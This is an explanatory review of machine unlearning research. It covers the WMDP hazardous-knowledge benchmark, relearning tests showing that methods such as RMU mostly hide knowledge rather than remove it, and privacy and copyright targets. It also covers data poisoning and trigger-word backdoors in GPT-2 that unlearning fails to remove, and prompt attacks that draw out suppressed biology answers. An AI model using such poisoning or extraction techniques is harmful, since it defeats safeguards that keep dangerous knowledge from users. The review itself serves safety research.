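**Training on wrong answers** replaces the truth with falsehoods. Deeb and Roger's version, Random Incorrect Answer, turns each wrong option in a multiple-choice question into a statement and trains the model on it. If an event happened in 1948 and the options are 1946, 1947, 1948 and 1949, the model trains on three false statements. The loss is lowest when the model gives each wrong year a probability of one third and the right year zero. Anyone who knew the four options could then find the right one by elimination.

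Roger suggests a more careful approach, in which the developer edits whole documents so that the model can't tell true facts from false ones. The model would then do almost as badly as if it knew nothing. But he warns that users could get false information, and that people might list the invented facts and filter them out.

A simpler option is to train the model to reply that it doesn't know. The forget term is the ordinary training loss on such replies, so it teaches the model to give them rather than to lose what it knows. Fan and colleagues count this as a form of unlearning, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as refusal.

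### How WMDP is built

WMDP starts with questions rather than documents. Specialists in each field worked out how an attacker might proceed, for example from choosing a pathogen to testing it, and then wrote questions about knowledge the attacker would need. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The work cost more than $200,000. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions, and another version has 4,157.

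Publishing the most dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about related but less dangerous knowledge instead. Some questions cover research that would come before a dangerous project, and others cover individual components of a weapon. They reason that a model without this knowledge probably lacks what it would need to help with an attack. But a model could know every answer and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

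Li and colleagues then assembled the forget sets separately. For biology, they used scientific papers from the database PubMed that were sources for the questions. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for documents on the benchmark's topics and kept the most relevant passages. The removal method never uses the questions themselves. They contrast this kind of unlearning with unlearning for copyright or privacy, and say they want methods capable of "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples".

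They had also collected ordinary texts on biology and computing for the retain set. But RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because the model could relearn the removed material from similar texts. They therefore used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still uses specialist documents as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set.

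The table shows how Zephyr-7B performed after each of four removal methods. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Guessing gives about 25% in every column.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |

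RMU lowered both WMDP scores the most and the MMLU score the least. SCRUB also reduced the model's score on a separate test of conversational ability from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU reduced it only to 7.10. RMU had similar effects on two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, whose biology scores fell from about 75% to between 30% and 34%.

Li and colleagues also checked whether scores on the public questions were a good guide to more dangerous knowledge. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr and Yi scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after removal with CUT, a closely related method from the same paper. This supports using WMDP as a proxy for the more dangerous knowledge, though only as far as multiple-choice questions can measure it.

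### What researchers give up

A developer who has applied RMU to a collection of virology papers can't tell one paper's author that the paper no longer influences the model. The paper may never have been in the training data. If it was, the model may still reflect its style, or details that the test questions don't cover. In the bridge example, a test with questions only about the opening year wouldn't show whether the model retained the detail about the night watchman.

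The developer also has to decide what belongs to the target. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, and the developer must decide whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The WMDP benchmark required many such choices. It mostly leaves out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, because removing it could hurt people with good intentions. It includes research on viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy, on the grounds that most members of the public would gain little from access to it, though a medical researcher might well disagree. The benchmark also includes chemistry questions, but the paper doesn't try to remove the knowledge these cover, because it was unclear whether the benefits would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

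Even a carefully chosen boundary may not match what the method removes. Triantafillou and colleagues describe work in which a model trained to forget how to commit theft may also forget how to make a bomb. That would be welcome, but the same tendency can remove knowledge worth keeping. When Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr, its results in college biology and college computer science held up, but its results in virology and computer security fell sharply. They conclude that the method removes too much, including introductory material.

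Retraining without the forget set would probably have kept most of that material, since textbooks and encyclopaedia articles would have remained in the training data. The loss is therefore probably an error even by the standard of full removal, unless introductory virology was part of the target. Wikitext did little to limit what the method removed, and Li and colleagues encourage others to try the specialist retain sets that they collected but didn't use.

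They also suggest keeping two versions of a model, one without the dangerous knowledge for the public and the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. This is a sensible compromise when the aim is to prevent misuse. It would not work for someone who wanted their personal data removed from the company's models, because the data would still influence the original.

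### An easier goal or the right one

Yoon and colleagues agree that retraining a leading language model is too expensive to serve as a standard, but they reject the conclusion that researchers should instead check whether the model still reveals the target. In their view, replacing influence removal with a more practical goal "does not resolve the difficulty; it obscures what guarantee is being claimed". They argue that researchers who can't retrain should either name and defend a substitute for the retrained model or say openly that they are pursuing a different goal.

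They also worry that if a benchmark counts failures to answer, the methods that block answers most reliably will rank highest, and researchers will come to treat blocking as better unlearning. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* gives some support for this concern. Instructing a model through its prompt lowered its scores on all three parts of WMDP about as much as SSD did, though much less than RMU did on biology and cybersecurity. A prompt leaves every parameter unchanged, so it lowered the scores without removing any influence or knowledge.

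One way to judge the objection in a particular case is to imagine that retraining cost nothing. A company that had agreed to delete the woman's blog post about the chess championship would then retrain without it. If in practice it trains the model never to mention her win, it has chosen a different goal because the original was too expensive, and the objection applies in full. But the makers of WMDP would gain nothing from retraining without one virology paper, or even without a few hundred if the same facts appeared elsewhere. With free retraining, they would leave out every document that taught the dangerous material, which is the counterfactual version of full removal. Full removal is therefore their original goal, though it is also convenient.

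Full removal is easier to test, but it is not easier to achieve. None of the methods Deeb and Roger tested removed a significant share of the information from the weights.

Yoon and colleagues say that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. They don't dispute the value of preventing misuse, but they object when researchers describe this suppression as data deletion. Fan and colleagues' study shows how easily this happens. They state that they chose WMDP because they want to remove capabilities, yet their formal definition describes the forget set as "a dataset whose influence must be erased". Their forget set is a collection of text about biosecurity, and they judge success mainly by how badly the model answers questions on the subject, not by how closely it resembles a retrained model.

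## Testing whether knowledge has been removed

A model that scores 25% on a four-option test may have lost the knowledge it needs, or it may still hold that knowledge in its weights but fail to use it. Relearning tests try to tell these cases apart by training the model a little further and checking whether it recovers knowledge that the new training did not supply. When Deeb and Roger did this with facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information was still in the weights. But relearning tests can mislead, because the extra training may teach the model how to answer.

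### Hidden and removed knowledge

Knowledge is removed if nobody could recover it from the weights, and hidden if the weights still contain it but the model doesn't normally produce it. The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. It also matters when a customer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and accidentally brings back dangerous knowledge.

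Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an earlier experiment in which RMU reduced a model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 29.9%. After further training on just five examples from the retain set, the model scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five harmless examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions about dangerous biology, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model after unlearning.

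The results of longer training are harder to interpret. Some researchers count how many training steps a model needs to regain its old score, but Deeb and Roger point out that this count has no reliable baseline. If a fact returns after 200 steps of training on similar material, the model may have recalled it or learned it again. A method that only slows fine-tuning could do well on such a test without removing anything.

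### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's solution is to use facts that reveal nothing about one another. Knowing that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect many such facts and split them at random into two parts, *T* and *V*.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
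3. Train the unlearned model further on *T*.
4. Measure its accuracy on *V*.

If the model now answers the questions in *V* correctly, it can't have learned the answers from *T*, so they must already have been in its weights. Training on *T* can recover them because unlearning methods tend to suppress many answers together, and undoing this for some often undoes it for the rest.

Deeb and Roger give the original model the same training and compare the two:

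$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

A lower rate means that the method removed more knowledge. But the rate is unlikely to reach zero, because the questions have four options. If the original model scores 80%, a model that has lost all the tested knowledge should still score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31%. If the unlearned model scores 72%, its recovery rate is 90%. After correcting both scores for guessing, it has regained about 85% of the original model's knowledge.

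They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts to remove | Where the model learned them | Data to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Five groups of academic subjects with little in common | Pretraining | Five other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
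| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for random names | Fine-tuning before the test | Some of the MMLU subjects |

Several WMDP questions rely on the same information, so Deeb and Roger used a strict filter to keep the facts independent, which left only 785 of 3,260 questions. Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions, of which four served as *T* and one as *V*.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They tested gradient difference, RMU and Random Incorrect Answer, the method that trains on false statements. They applied each method to plain statements of the facts but tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so a method that suppressed only one wording would not pass. To limit the damage to other knowledge, they allowed accuracy on the retained material to fall by at most 5% of its original value, for instance from 60% to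 57%.

Gradient difference and RMU both made the models much worse at answering the questions, while Random Incorrect Answer had less effect. After training on *T*, however, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of pretrained facts. The limit on damage doesn't explain this, because training on *T* still restored a high score on the removed facts when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%.

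They also checked whether the test could find knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays but not others. The first half hadn't changed, so it must still have contained the information. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and was 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Training on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other suppressed birthdays to 83%.

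A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that a method hid the facts, but a low one doesn't prove that it removed them. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring the facts in *T* might not restore those in *V*. The test also can't show whether a general skill such as programming has been removed, because practising some programming problems helps a model solve others.

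### Facts taught just before the test

On Random Birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer had rates below 35%. That is close to the best possible result, because guessing alone gives a recovery rate of about 25% if the original model answers nearly every question correctly.

Testing only on this dataset would suggest that two of the three methods remove information almost completely, but neither did so for pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. However, they tried only one dataset of this kind, and birthdays of invented people also differ from real events in other ways. A famous date may appear in hundreds of different contexts in the training data, whereas each birthday appeared in only a few similar sentences.

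An earlier version of the experiment gave the opposite result because of a mistake in the data. Some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and training on *T* seemed to recover the removed facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer.

This limits what researchers can conclude from TOFU, which also relies on fine-tuning. A method that passes a relearning test on TOFU may still fail on knowledge from pretraining, such as virology. Deeb and Roger recommend that anyone who claims to remove dangerous knowledge test the method on facts learned in pretraining.

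### What a retrained model adds

The recovery rate uses the original model to show how well a model can do if it has lost nothing. Fully interpreting a relearning test also requires knowing how well a model would do if it had never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger checked this for Random Birthdays by training a model on *T* without first teaching it any birthdays. Its best score on *V* was 31.2%, only slightly above guessing. They couldn't do the same for pretrained facts, because Llama 3 had already seen them.

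In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran relearning tests on image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, and the model was a ResNet-18. The model retrained without these pictures recognised slightly fewer than half of them. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling, also reduced accuracy on the pictures to about 50%, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the methods had worked.

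Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the models a little further on the retain set, without any of the removed pictures. The retrained model's accuracy on the removed pictures barely changed, but the accuracy of models unlearned with SCRUB, random relabelling and some other methods rose to nearly 100%. The further training was the same in every case, so the retained pictures alone can't explain the recovery. These unlearned models must have kept something from their original training on the removed pictures.

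The comparison is even more useful when the further training includes some of the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues also added 10 or 100 of the removed aeroplanes and measured accuracy on the rest. Even the retrained model improved slightly, because pictures of unusual aeroplanes can help a classifier recognise others. Suppose the retrained model's accuracy rose from 45% to 52% while an unlearned model's rose from 48% to 98%. New learning would account for roughly seven points, so most of the unlearned model's 50-point gain would have to come from what it had kept.

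The results depend on the choice of pictures, as they do in other tests of influence removal. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed typical aeroplanes, the retrained model recognised nearly all of them before any further training, so there was almost nothing to recover. Recovery was also somewhat weaker when the further training used new pictures instead of the retain set, so old training pictures may be especially good at reviving what a model learned alongside them.

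They found that the models most likely to recover had moved only a short distance from their original parameters. They designed methods to move the model further, for example by adding random noise to every weight and then training on the retain set. These methods made the models much more resistant to relearning, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

These experiments concern influence removal in image classifiers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. It notes that harmless training should ideally not bring forgotten content back in a retrained model, but that unlearned models tend to recover it. It attributes the recovery to syntax, the structure of the sentences in the training text.

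### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that some relearning tests supply the knowledge they are supposed to detect. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictitious author. Training the language model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions significantly raised its accuracy on other questions, even though Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed and could not have known anything about the fictitious authors beforehand.

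If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a researcher might have concluded that it had kept hidden knowledge of TOFU. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to patterns shared by the questions. GPT-4 invented all the authors in TOFU, so the right answers may have regularities that a model can pick up without having learned about any of them.

Multiple-choice questions about real subjects can have similar patterns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A model that learned this habit from *T* would do better on *V* without recovering any biology. The original model in Deeb and Roger's recovery rate can learn the same habit, but that doesn't cancel the effect, because the habit helps a model that already knows most of the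 answers much less than it helps one that knows none.

This makes the result for WMDP-Deduped harder to interpret than the one for Years. All the options in Years are dates, so choosing the longest wouldn't help, and Deeb and Roger still found a recovery rate of at least 88%. Feng and colleagues' criticism therefore weakens some of the evidence that unlearning hides knowledge, but leaves the main finding largely intact.

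The format of the test also affects the result. Testers can score a multiple-choice question by checking which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the full text of each answer. In Feng and colleagues' tests on WMDP biology, models that had gone through further training often regained their original accuracy when scored by letter but recovered less when scored by text, especially after NPO. Recovery also took fewer examples when the further training used the same format as the unlearning.

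The answer format can change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues tested how easily a short prompt could draw out each right answer. When the model had to choose a letter, both RMU and NPO reduced the success rate. When it had to write the answer out, RMU still tended to reduce the rate, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

A prompt can supply information too. Feng and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 100 words or word fragments can carry about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to specify the answers to 55% of the biology questions. A long, carefully optimised prompt could therefore contain the answers, though the calculation doesn't show that any particular prompt does. They also optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, and when they gave that prompt to an ordinary copy of the model, the copy's score rose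 from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of the gain could come from better exam technique rather than biology supplied by the prompt, but either way the higher score would be poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

They recommend that testers add as little information as possible, report how much they added, and test the model in the formats its users will use. A high score in one format can show that removal failed, even if the model does badly in another. If a model reliably picks the right year from four equally plausible dates, its weights contain information about the answer, whether or not it can write the year in a sentence.

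### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues built something close to the missing reference model for dangerous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had filtered out biology related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version used a second model to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, though training the models itself required a lot of computation.

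These models only roughly match the counterfactual definition of full removal, because the filters can miss relevant text and discard harmless text. But they show how a language model behaves when it has never learned most of the subject, which is what an unlearned model should resemble.

O'Brien and colleagues first removed biology questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder test, which scores each answer separately so that the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than guessing on this test, and the researchers observed no damage to unrelated abilities.

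They then trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, so the articles had not taught them the subject. But models that had learned the subject and then gone through circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, quickly lost their protection. Circuit breaking must have hidden the knowledge they recovered. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same pattern with aeroplanes, but this result is from a language model and concerns knowledge from pretraining.

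Further training on the dangerous subject itself can teach it even to a model that knows nothing about it. The filtered models resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million words or word fragments, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand. A model that relearned the subject much faster than the filtered models did would probably have started with some knowledge of it.

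The filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This is a limitation for safety, but it doesn't mean that filtering failed to keep the knowledge out of the weights, since a person who has never studied virology can also find an answer in a paragraph. Circuit breaking often prevented models from using the passage, which may be safer, but a model that merely lacked the knowledge would still be able to use it.

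One failed experiment supports the warning from Feng and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen some filtered models by training them on deliberately false texts about dangerous biology. The models' scores often went up, even though false statements shouldn't teach a model the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

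### Related knowledge that survives

Even without further training, a test can miss knowledge if its questions are too close to the forget set. Jia and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning Llama 3 on twelve novels and fan fiction based on them, then applying NPO to one fantasy novel published after the model's pretraining data ended. They scored the fan fiction with a standard membership inference measure. The further a sentence was from the novel's sentences in the model's internal representation, the less thoroughly the model appeared to have forgotten it.

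The fan fiction was in the fine-tuning data but not in the forget set, so a model retrained without the novel would still have learned from it. The surviving knowledge is therefore mainly a problem if the aim is to remove the knowledge completely, and a test on the novel alone would not detect it.

Jia and colleagues then designed a way to generate such test sentences automatically. They trained a copy of the model on the forget set, and kept new sentences that this training had made more probable but were far from the originals in the model's internal representation. They applied NPO and RMU to three language models, using the novel, a collection of toxic comments and a set of texts on dangerous biology. They scored the resulting 18 unlearned models on seven common measures.

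In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores for the new sentences and the forget set differed by more than half a standard deviation. The model usually appeared to have forgotten the new sentences less thoroughly than the forget set. On the novel, for example, the average scores on one measure differed by 2.13 standard deviations after NPO on Llama 3. But sometimes the model appeared to have forgotten the new sentences more thoroughly, especially on one of the measures for dangerous biology.

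Jia and colleagues looked for sentences on which the measures would disagree, so the 61.1% is not an estimate of how much related knowledge survives. They also had no retrained models for comparison. The experiment shows that a good score on the forget set doesn't guarantee a good score on related text, and that none of the seven measures was consistent in every case.

### Harmless knowledge that disappears

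Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extended WMDP with 100 harmless expert-level questions about biology and 100 about cybersecurity, all on topics close to the dangerous ones. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions. A human expert confirmed that the cybersecurity questions were correct and safe, but nobody with similar expertise checked the biology questions.

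Before unlearning, Llama 3 answered all the harmless biology questions correctly, and Zephyr answered 98% correctly. Their scores after unlearning ranged from 26% to 67% across five methods. With 100 questions, chance can shift a score by up to about ten percentage points, which is much less than these drops.

General tests can miss this damage almost entirely. After RMU, Zephyr's score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6% on MMLU and from 72.0% to 69.2% on school and college biology. On the harmless questions close to the target, its score fell from 98% to 47%. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so losing most of the knowledge in one small area hardly affects the overall score.

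Some of these questions might depend on facts that belong to the target, in which case even perfect removal would lower the score. Measuring by how much would require a filtered model. But the developers of these methods want to keep safe knowledge, so drops this large are a serious problem whatever their cause.

### Newer methods

Diamant and colleagues tested several newer methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison, ELM is meant to erase a concept from a language model, and OrthoGrad dates from 2025. The table gives these methods' results for biology on Llama 3. The second column shows the highest score on the dangerous questions when they tried to draw out the answers with prompts.

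| Method | Dangerous questions | Highest score after extraction attempts | MMLU | Nearby harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look almost equally good in the first column, but SimNPO's score more than doubled when Diamant and colleagues tried to draw out the answers. RMU resisted these attempts best, but it also did the most damage to related harmless knowledge and lowered the MMLU score by about 20 points. The model may have resisted mainly because it could no longer handle biology at all. Diamant and colleagues suggest that RMU may have erased the knowledge from the weights, but prompting alone can't establish that. In Deeb and Roger's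 experiments, RMU models regained most of their accuracy after further training.

Two other recent methods target this weakness. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) adds a penalty to the unlearning loss to make it harder for later changes to bring the knowledge back. With a weak penalty, the model remained highly vulnerable. A stronger penalty made it more resistant but lowered its accuracy on questions it should still answer correctly. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell even on the retain set.

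*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines gradient ascent with added noise and measures success by how slowly the model relearns the forget set. It reports better resistance to recovery while preserving accuracy on the retained data. But slow relearning is evidence of removal only if a model retrained without the forget set would learn it at a similar speed, since a model that learned everything more slowly would also score well.

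In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) test six methods on three language models and reach a similar conclusion. They find that unlearning tends either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model's general abilities.

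## Which target fits which purpose

Influence removal suits requests about particular data, such as photographs that someone has withdrawn or training images that an attacker is known to have doctored. Full removal suits dangerous knowledge and corrupted data that the developer has only partly found. But complaints about privacy and copyright are often about a model's output, which neither target fully controls. Bogen and colleagues therefore distinguish removing data from output suppression, which makes users less likely to see certain content. A developer can suppress output by fine-tuning the model or by filtering its answers before they reach the user.

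Removing the influence of training data does not imply removing knowledge, or vice versa. A developer could delete every page containing a certain phone number and retrain the model, which might still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A filter could reliably block the number while those pages still influenced the model.

### Personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, has exceptions. For example, a company may keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation or for certain purposes in the public interest. Bogen and colleagues think it would probably be extreme to read the article as requiring a company to delete a whole model because one person asked, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

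Regulators have more drastic options when a developer had no right to use the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models in December 2024. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), the authorities can fine the developer, temporarily limit its use of the data, or order it to erase certain people's data, part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. Any such order must be proportionate, and one consideration is whether the developer could retrain the model instead. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists an order to retrain among the possible measures.

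These remedies mostly concern data and whole models, so influence removal fits them better than full removal does. Retraining without the unlawful data would meet an order to retrain. It is less clear whether an approximation that takes less compute would be enough, and Bogen and colleagues leave that to policymakers and regulators. The question matters in practice because retraining could take longer than the law allows. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, with a possible extension, while repeating Grok 4's training on 100,000 chips would take more than three months.

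The opinion also covers models that hold no personal data. Data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, and the board wants authorities to decide case by case whether a model counts as anonymous, as SCL reported in *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024). If a developer broke the law in training but then made the model anonymous, the breach should not make it unlawful to use the model, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. A developer who relied on this would need to show more than the removal of one person's page's influence, because the model might still hold personal data from other pages.

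What the developer should remove depends on what the woman who won the chess championship requests. If she withdraws only her blog post, the developer should remove that post's influence, and the model may go on naming her as the winner. The newspaper report and the club's list are also personal data about her, so if she asks the developer to erase everything about her, the forget set includes them too, unless the developer has a lawful reason to keep them, such as the exception some jurisdictions make for information that is already public. If the newspaper report lawfully stays in the training data, Yoon and colleagues would expect both a retrained model and a correctly unlearned one to be able to give her name.

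Finding her data is also difficult. Deletion laws tend to be written for data with a clear boundary, such as everything linked to a user's account, but developers rarely organise training data by the person it concerns. With photographs, the developer also has to decide whether to delete family pictures that show other people, or street scenes with her in the background.

If she mainly wants strangers to stop learning about her win, output suppression is closer to what she needs. One precedent is a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court, which required Google to hide certain results from people searching in EU countries but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge suppression by whether the developer made a reasonable effort, for instance by testing how hard it is to extract the hidden information. But a filter may need to store her name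 to block it. Suppression would not help someone who objects to the company holding her data at all.

Some privacy problems remain even if the developer deletes every page about a person. A user could tell the model a woman's age and address, and the model might correctly guess something about her health from what it learned about similar people. California treats such a guess as her personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of her. Neither target would prevent the guess, because it comes from other people's data and the user's prompt.

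### Copyright

A copyright dispute can involve two questions: whether the developer was allowed to copy a work for training, and whether the model's output is too close to that work. Bogen and colleagues discuss both under US law, which protects the expression in a work but not its facts or ideas. Courts ask whether a later work is "substantially similar" in expression, and nobody has reduced that judgment to a formula.

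Copying a work for training may count as fair use, a defence that depends on the facts of each case, including the effect on the market for the original. In the most comparable earlier cases, courts accepted intermediate copies made to produce something new. Bogen and colleagues expect courts to be less willing to excuse an output that is substantially similar to the original, unless the output parodies or comments on the original.

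Influence removal mainly addresses the first question. If the developer had no right to train on its copy of a novel, retraining without that copy removes what it contributed, but the new model may still produce something too close to the novel. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The training data contained no unlicensed copies of copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some probably taken at Disney parks. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model drew a figure that a court might find substantially similar to him.

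Full removal would also cover those photographs, but it could easily remove more than copyright protects. A model without any knowledge of a novel could not identify its author or help a student criticise it. To be sure that an image generator could not draw Spiderman, a developer might have to remove comic books, spiders and the combination of red and blue. This would block parodies, which may be lawful, along with imitations. Whether an image is lawful also depends on what people do with it. For example, someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to be held liable.

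Output suppression addresses the second question most directly, though it has the same difficulty with parody. It also means that some part of the product must be able to recognize Spiderman. A developer who removed him from the image generator and added a filter to catch any remaining likenesses would probably have to train the filter on pictures of him.

Retraining is also limited as evidence of what caused a model's output. Suppose an artist sues because a model's picture resembles hers, and the company retrains without her picture and gets a similar result. The company could argue that the model would have produced the picture anyway, so her work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies of her picture, or works based on it, may still be in the training data. Similarly, in the bridge example, removing page 417 doesn't change the opening year the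 model gives because 999 other pages state it. If the retrained model produced a different picture, the artist would also have trouble proving that her work was the cause, since two models trained on identical data can produce different pictures. Retraining many times would show how much of the difference was due to chance, but it would not remove any copies still in the data.

### Poisoned and mislabelled data

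An attacker poisons a model by adding doctored examples to its training data. If the developer later finds all of them, influence removal and full removal have the same target, because the forget set contains every example that taught the model the bad behaviour. This makes poisoning a good test of unlearning methods, since a developer can measure directly whether the behaviour is gone.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) ran this test on eight unlearning methods. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data for a ResNet-18 image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model they fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They then gave each method all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training or fine-tuning.

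One attack was meant to reduce the image classifier's overall accuracy. The table shows its accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images after ten passes of training or unlearning. A model retrained without the poisoned data scored 89.24%.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
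| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| CF-k | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Fine-tuning on the retain set recovered between 80% and 87% of the lost accuracy, so the paper's title is too sweeping for this attack. But the results gave little reason to prefer unlearning to retraining, which reached 87.04% with only two passes, while the best unlearning method reached 84.34%. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier to guessing among ten categories.

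Subtler attacks were harder to undo. In one, slight changes to training images made the classifier mislabel a test image the attacker had chosen, while its other answers stayed normal. In another, the attacker changed the labels on reviews containing a trigger word, such as "Disney", to control how GPT-2 classified any review with that word. Fine-tuning on the retain set usually failed against targeted attacks like these, even when general accuracy was good. Gradient ascent helped against the attack on the image classifier but not the one on GPT-2, and no method dealt with every attack.

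Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a harmless form of poisoning that tests influence removal without any retrained models. Before training, the developer adds random noise to some of the images and keeps a record of it. After unlearning, the developer calculates, for each of these images,

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here ξ is the noise added to the image, σ is its standard deviation, and *g* is the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel of the clean image would change the model's loss. If the model never trained on the noise, *g* and ξ are unrelated, and the values of *I* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise moves the mean above zero.

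Suppose the mean after unlearning is 0.3. A cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of unused noise patterns would flag only about 2% of the used ones, so the test is weak evidence about any single image. But across 750 images, a mean of 0.3 is about eight times what chance would normally produce. An ordinary membership attack suggested that most of the eight methods had worked, while this test found traces of the noise after all of them. This test must be planned before training, and it measures the influence of the added noise, which may be easier or harder to remove than the influence of the images themselves.

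Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison is hard to remove because it moves the model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples would, and in directions that training on clean examples hardly affects. They found support for both explanations in simple linear models. This matches the linear experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, in which the retained examples revealed almost none of the change that retraining required. *MUBox* (2025) reports that success at removing poison varies with the type of attack and its settings.

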